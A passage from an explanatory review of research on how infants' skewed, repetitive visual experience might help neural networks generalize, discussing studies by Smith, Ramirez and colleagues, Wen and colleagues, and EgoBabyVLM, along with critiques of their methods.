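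The chick experiments fit this explanation too. An animal that can recognize an object from new angles after seeing almost nothing else probably hatches with a visual system suited to the task. But the chicks also needed slow, smooth input, and shape-bias training changed the age at which children showed the bias, so experience matters as well. A fairly generic network trained on Sam's recordings learned some nouns without built-in assumptions about language, but far fewer than a two-year-old knows, so its success does not show that children manage without such assumptions.

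Smith and Slone can accept some inborn mechanisms, since they hold that learning depends on both the learner and the data. Their advice to machine-learning researchers is harder to defend, because a standard network may gain nothing from skewed data if such data help only a learner that already has the right biases.

### Skew in web data

Smith and Slone contrasted infants' skewed experience with collections of photographs that adults had framed. The contrast works well for ImageNet, whose builders evened out its categories, but less well for the web data that many newer models learn from. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted how often ImageNet's categories appear in several web collections of captioned pictures. The counts were extremely uneven, with much the same pattern in each collection.

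Wen and colleagues then examined how this affects models. Classifiers trained on such data tend to do better on common categories. CLIP, the program that Tan and colleagues used to match speech with images, was less affected. One reason is that at each training step it compares a picture only with the captions in the current batch, so common categories are not always among the alternatives when it learns a rare one. Ordinary classifiers also became less biased when Wen and colleagues trained them with a small, changing selection of categories at each step.

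In these experiments, skew was an obstacle that good training methods could overcome. With the amount of data held constant, extreme imbalance made models more biased, while more variety within each category made them less biased. But Wen and colleagues measured bias towards common categories, and did not test whether learning a few objects thoroughly helps with new ones.

The two kinds of data still differ within categories. For a common category such as "cup", a web collection contains a great many different cups but seldom a long series of views of any one, while an infant's experience is skewed towards one or two cups that she sees every day. Smith's argument would be better if it focused on this lack of repeated instances in web collections rather than on a lack of skew in general.

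### The comparison with two-year-olds since 2017

Smith and Slone wrote that computer vision had not yet matched two-year-olds at learning a category from one example, though they noted a possible exception in a study of shape bias in neural networks by Samuel Ritter and colleagues. Their broader claim that machines need extensive training on every category is now out of date, because models like CLIP can sort photographs into categories using only the category names, without further training on labelled examples.

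Such a model has probably been trained on many captioned pictures of tractors, while the child had never seen one, so the two are not doing quite the same thing. A fair comparison would use invented objects that are new to both. It would also account for what each had seen before, since the child learns from a few cups, a few faces and perhaps one dog.

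## Experiments on learning from skewed and repetitive images, up to 2026

In a case study published in 1987, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis followed her one-year-old son's experiences with ducks. He saw three very often: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Smith's group, uses his ducks to introduce a puzzle. In studies of people and of machines, learners usually generalize better after training on large and varied sets. An infant sees only a few ducks, cups and shoes, yet seems to recognize a new shoe about as readily as her own.

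Ramirez and colleagues propose that a single object can provide much of the variety in what a learner sees. A learner might therefore learn better from many views of one cup and occasional views of others than from an even mixture.

The puzzle depends on infants generalizing this early. That is less certain than the paper implies, because part of its evidence is Bergelson and Swingley's disputed 2012 experiment.

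### How often infants see the same object

The images came from the mealtime recordings of 14 infants that Clerkin and Smith had studied in 2022. Ramirez and colleagues chose eight categories that were often in view and whose names children learn early: bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window. They took one frame for every five seconds of video, which gave them 11,549 images.

The 2017 study had counted objects by category, so it did not distinguish one cup from another. This time trained coders gave each object its own label, which let them follow a particular spoon from one meal to the next. Two coders who examined the same images agreed on more than 84% of them.

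Across all of an infant's recorded meals, the most frequent instance of a category accounted for 48% of that category's appearances on average, and the top three accounted for 78%. Tables were the most repetitive category, with one table making up 75% of appearances, and chairs were the least repetitive, at 29%. Within a single meal, the most frequent instance accounted for 61% of appearances on average, and the top three for 92%.

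These figures cover only a few days of each infant's life, and the researchers chose the categories partly because they are common at meals. An infant's favourite cup may change over the months, and things infants mostly see outdoors or in books may be less repetitive. But most homes have few tables and bowls, so the basic pattern is unlikely to be unique to these 14 infants.

### Similarity networks and the meaning of "lumpy"

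Seeing one cup many times would add little if all the views were nearly identical, so Ramirez and colleagues measured how alike the images were. For each image, software counted the pixels in each of 512 colour ranges, then compared the counts for every pair of images within a category. Images of an infant's most frequent instance were more alike, on average, than other images of the same category, but some pairs of images of the same object differed greatly.

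The researchers then drew a network for each infant and category. Each image is a point, and a line links two images if their similarity is in the top 10%. Two measures describe the network:

- Average degree is the average number of links per image.
- Average connectivity is the number of separate routes between two images, averaged over all pairs. Routes count as separate only if they have no images in common along the way.

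Suppose the only route from a picture of a blue sippy cup to a picture of a white mug goes through a picture of a white sippy cup. The connectivity between the blue sippy cup and the white mug is then one. If a second route goes through a picture of a blue mug, the connectivity is two.

A set of images is lumpy if it has clusters of near-duplicates, links between the clusters, and a lot of variety overall. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that this structure gives a learner several ways to connect a new cup with cups it already knows.

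Some clusters would appear by chance in any network, so the researchers built three kinds of comparison network with the same number of points and the same cut-off for a link. In the first, they scattered points at random in a square and linked those close together. In the second, they shuffled the real images among infants and categories, so that one infant's bottle might end up among another infant's cups. In the third, they shuffled the images in blocks of up to six successive frames, or about 30 seconds of video. Frames taken seconds apart tend to look alike whatever they show, and the blocks preserved that similarity.

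The infants' networks had higher average degree and connectivity than the comparison networks. The pattern was similar when the researchers used three other measures of similarity instead of colour counts. Longer blocks made the shuffled networks better connected, so closeness in time explains part of the lumpiness.

It is harder to separate the effect of seeing the same cup repeatedly from that of seeing the same kitchen repeatedly. Ramirez and colleagues compared whole images because infants see whole scenes, and 53% of the images contained more than one of the eight categories. Two different cups on the same high-chair tray could therefore count as near-duplicates. Shuffling images among infants also mixed their kitchens, and the average meal lasted 11 minutes, much longer than a 30-second block. Some of the lumpiness probably comes from the room, the table and the light. The researchers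 deliberately shuffled infants as well as categories because they think the surroundings may help infants learn categories, but the experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of seeing one object repeatedly.

### Training machines on lumpy and uniform sets

To find out whether lumpy data help a learner, Ramirez and colleagues trained neural networks. They did not test any infants.

Their first set of images came from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional computer models of objects. They took eight objects from each of six categories (airplane, bed, bottle, car, chair and camera) and made pictures of them from random angles, without backgrounds. Six objects per category were for training and the other two for testing. Each category had about 600 training images, divided in one of two ways:

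| Training set | Most frequent object | Each of the other five objects |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.7% (about 100 images) | 16.7% (about 100 images) |
| Lumpy | 35% (about 210 images) | 13% (about 78 images) |

The researchers chose at random which object would be the most frequent. The 35% matches the infant who contributed the most data, so the skew is milder than the 48% average for all the infants.

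The second source was PetFace, a collection of photographs of animals' faces. The six categories were dog, cat, pig, Java sparrow, chimpanzee and ferret, with 250 training images each. The uniform sets had 250 different animals per category and one picture of each. The lumpy sets averaged about 190 animals per category, with extra pictures of one animal, including mirror images. All the test pictures showed animals that were not in the training sets.

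Ramirez and colleagues trained three fairly small networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and TinyViT, from scratch on these images. Training involves some randomness, so they repeated it three to eight times for each network and image set.

Networks trained on the lumpy sets scored higher on new instances by about 3.8 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.8). Ramirez and colleagues do not state the unit, but percentage points would fit the accuracies they report. ResNet-50 was right about 57% of the time after training on the uniform ShapeNet set, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gain was modest, and the networks were still wrong much of the time.

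The ShapeNet result is nevertheless surprising. The lumpy and uniform sets had the same six objects per category and the same total number of pictures. Showing the networks more pictures of one chair and fewer of the other five helped them recognize two chairs they had never seen. Images within a category were only slightly more alike (less than 3%) in the lumpy sets than in the uniform ones.

An earlier version of the paper, which used only ResNet-50 and ShapeNet, also varied the viewing angles. One pair of training sets used random views, another used views like those toddlers tend to show themselves, and a third avoided such views. The lumpy set did better in each pair, so the benefit did not depend on a particular choice of angles.

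Ramirez and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A network that learns how one sippy cup's appearance can change may also learn how other cups' appearance changes, which is close to what Smith and Slone proposed in 2017. The links between clusters may also help the network find the features that different cups share. Both explanations would fit Bambach and colleagues' finding that a mixture of similar and different views of toys worked best, but the accuracy scores do not show which is right.

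### Weaknesses of the machine experiment

Every category had the same number of training images, so the experiment tested skew among instances, such as seeing one cup more often than other cups. It did not test the skew among categories that the 2017 study found and Smith and Slone emphasized. The new result therefore does not show that a machine would learn better from many more images of cups than of tractors.

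The ShapeNet test used only 12 new objects, two per category. If the most frequent chair in the lumpy set resembled the two test chairs, the network would do better for a reason unrelated to lumpiness. Such coincidences would partly cancel out across six categories. But retraining on the same pictures shows only how much the training process varies, not how much the result depends on the choice of objects. A stronger test would make each object the most frequent one in turn.

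The variation between training runs was also large compared with the gain. For ResNet-50 on the uniform ShapeNet set, the standard deviation was about three percentage points. Ramirez and colleagues trained the network another 80 times on that set, and the average was 58%, compared with 57% in the original eight runs. The gain is therefore unlikely to be explained by a baseline that was low by chance, at least for that network.

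The PetFace comparison is more relevant to Smith's criticism of web data, because no animal appears twice in the uniform sets. But only the lumpy sets included mirror images. Developers often add altered copies of pictures to help networks generalize, so mirroring could explain some or all of the benefit on PetFace. On the other hand, the lumpy sets contained almost a quarter fewer animals, which one might expect to make them worse.

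Ramirez and colleagues suggest that altered copies may help because they make a training set lumpier. If so, mirroring is one way to produce the effect they are studying. They could test this by adding mirror images of many different animals to the uniform sets, so that both kinds of set had the same number of mirror images.

It is also unclear whether the PetFace sets were lumpier. The researchers measured the networks of training images in four ways, this time using the most similar 5% of pairs. The table gives the average connectivity, which should be higher for lumpy sets.

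| Measure of similarity | ShapeNet uniform | ShapeNet lumpy | PetFace uniform | PetFace lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour counts | 12.0 | 20.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| GIST (overall layout of the scene) | 15.8 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| PE-Spatial (parts and their positions) | 12.1 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| CLIP (meaning of the picture) | 14.1 | 14.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

On ShapeNet, colour counts and PE-Spatial show a clear difference. On PetFace, only PE-Spatial shows much difference in the expected direction, and GIST and CLIP show the opposite. Ramirez and colleagues argue that GIST and CLIP suit whole scenes better than faces, and that the animals' colours are too similar for colour counts to help. This is plausible, but only one of the four measures then supports the claim that the PetFace sets were lumpier, so the networks may have benefited from something else about the extra pictures.

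The researchers call the link between lumpy experience and generalization in infants a conjecture that needs further experiments and computer models. They also think evolution has almost certainly prepared the human visual system to learn about objects, so they do not claim that experience alone explains this learning. They say only that lumpy data "may" help machines learn from small sets of images. Their experiments used 3,600 training images or fewer, and the benefit could shrink or disappear with millions.

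### Skew and repetition in transformers

Ramirez and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Stephanie Chan and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Chan's team found that transformers developed the ability to learn from examples in their input, without further training, when their training data had two properties. The data were "bursty", meaning that an item tended to appear several times close together, and they included many rare categories. An infant's experience is similar in some ways, since a bowl may be in view throughout one meal and absent from the next.

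In 2025 Nicolas Zucchet, Chan and colleagues found that repetition can also help transformers learn sooner to pick out the few relevant items in a long input.

These studies show that evenly spread data are not always best, but they concern a different kind of learning. Chan's transformers used examples in their input, whereas the networks that Ramirez and colleagues trained had to store what they learned about chairs and use it to recognize new ones. Data that help with one kind of learning may not help with the other.

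### Models trained on infants' own views

Another approach is to train models directly on what children see. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and parents playing with 24 toys and found that the children's views were more diverse than the parents'. Simulating this diversity helped them train better image classifiers, including for pictures not taken with head cameras.

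*Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* trained models on recordings from 38 toddlers. The models learned to recognize objects better from images that followed the toddlers' real eye movements than from images that followed random ones or none. Both studies suggest that children get useful views of objects, but neither tested whether it helps to see some objects more often than others.

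Models trained on longer recordings of everyday life have done much worse than models trained on collections that people have selected. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on roughly similar amounts of pictures and language from four sources: 863 hours of BabyView video, recordings from adults' head cameras, instructional videos and a collection of captioned photographs. They tested the models on words and grammar with about 3,700 questions, on which guessing would score 50%.

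| Training data | Accuracy of a model that matches pictures with text | Accuracy of a model that writes captions |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The questions used words from each model's own training data, so unfamiliar words do not explain why the models trained on BabyView failed. Frank and colleagues' much better result with BabyView came from a model whose visual system had already learned from internet images.

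Lin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how well the words match the pictures. Like Tan and colleagues, they found that speech in BabyView seldom describes what is in view. To test this explanation, they mismatched the captioned photographs and their captions by shuffling the captions. The picture-matching model's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when they shuffled three quarters of the captions, and to 48.8% when they shuffled all of them.

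This shows that mismatched words harm learning, since the photographs and captions were otherwise the same, but not that they explain the whole gap. With three quarters of the captions shuffled, the model still did much better than the one trained on BabyView. But an even smaller share of utterances in BabyView match the scene, perhaps 10% to 16% by Frank and colleagues' estimates, and Lin and colleagues did not test a comparable level of shuffling.

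The pictures themselves also seem to matter. On object recognition tests that did not involve language, the visual part of the picture-matching model scored about 66 out of 100 after training on the photographs with all the captions wrong. The BabyView version scored about 51, so poorly matched speech is unlikely to explain the difference. However, most of the tests used photographs that people had chosen, which favored models trained on similar photographs.

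These results count against Smith's 2018 suggestion that infants' head-camera images alone might make machines one-shot learners, but not against lumpy data in particular. BabyView is probably more repetitive than the captioned photographs, but it also has more clutter, less clear views, and shorter, less relevant speech. Any of these differences could lower a model's score and hide a benefit from repetition.

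Researchers could isolate the effect of repetition by training the same model on two equal-sized sets of BabyView frames. One set would keep the natural mix of objects, and the other would spread its frames more evenly across individual cups, chairs and other objects. The categories, the clarity of the views and the accompanying speech would need to be as similar as possible in both sets. A separate comparison could vary how often each category appears, to test the effect of the skew that Clerkin and colleagues found in 2017.
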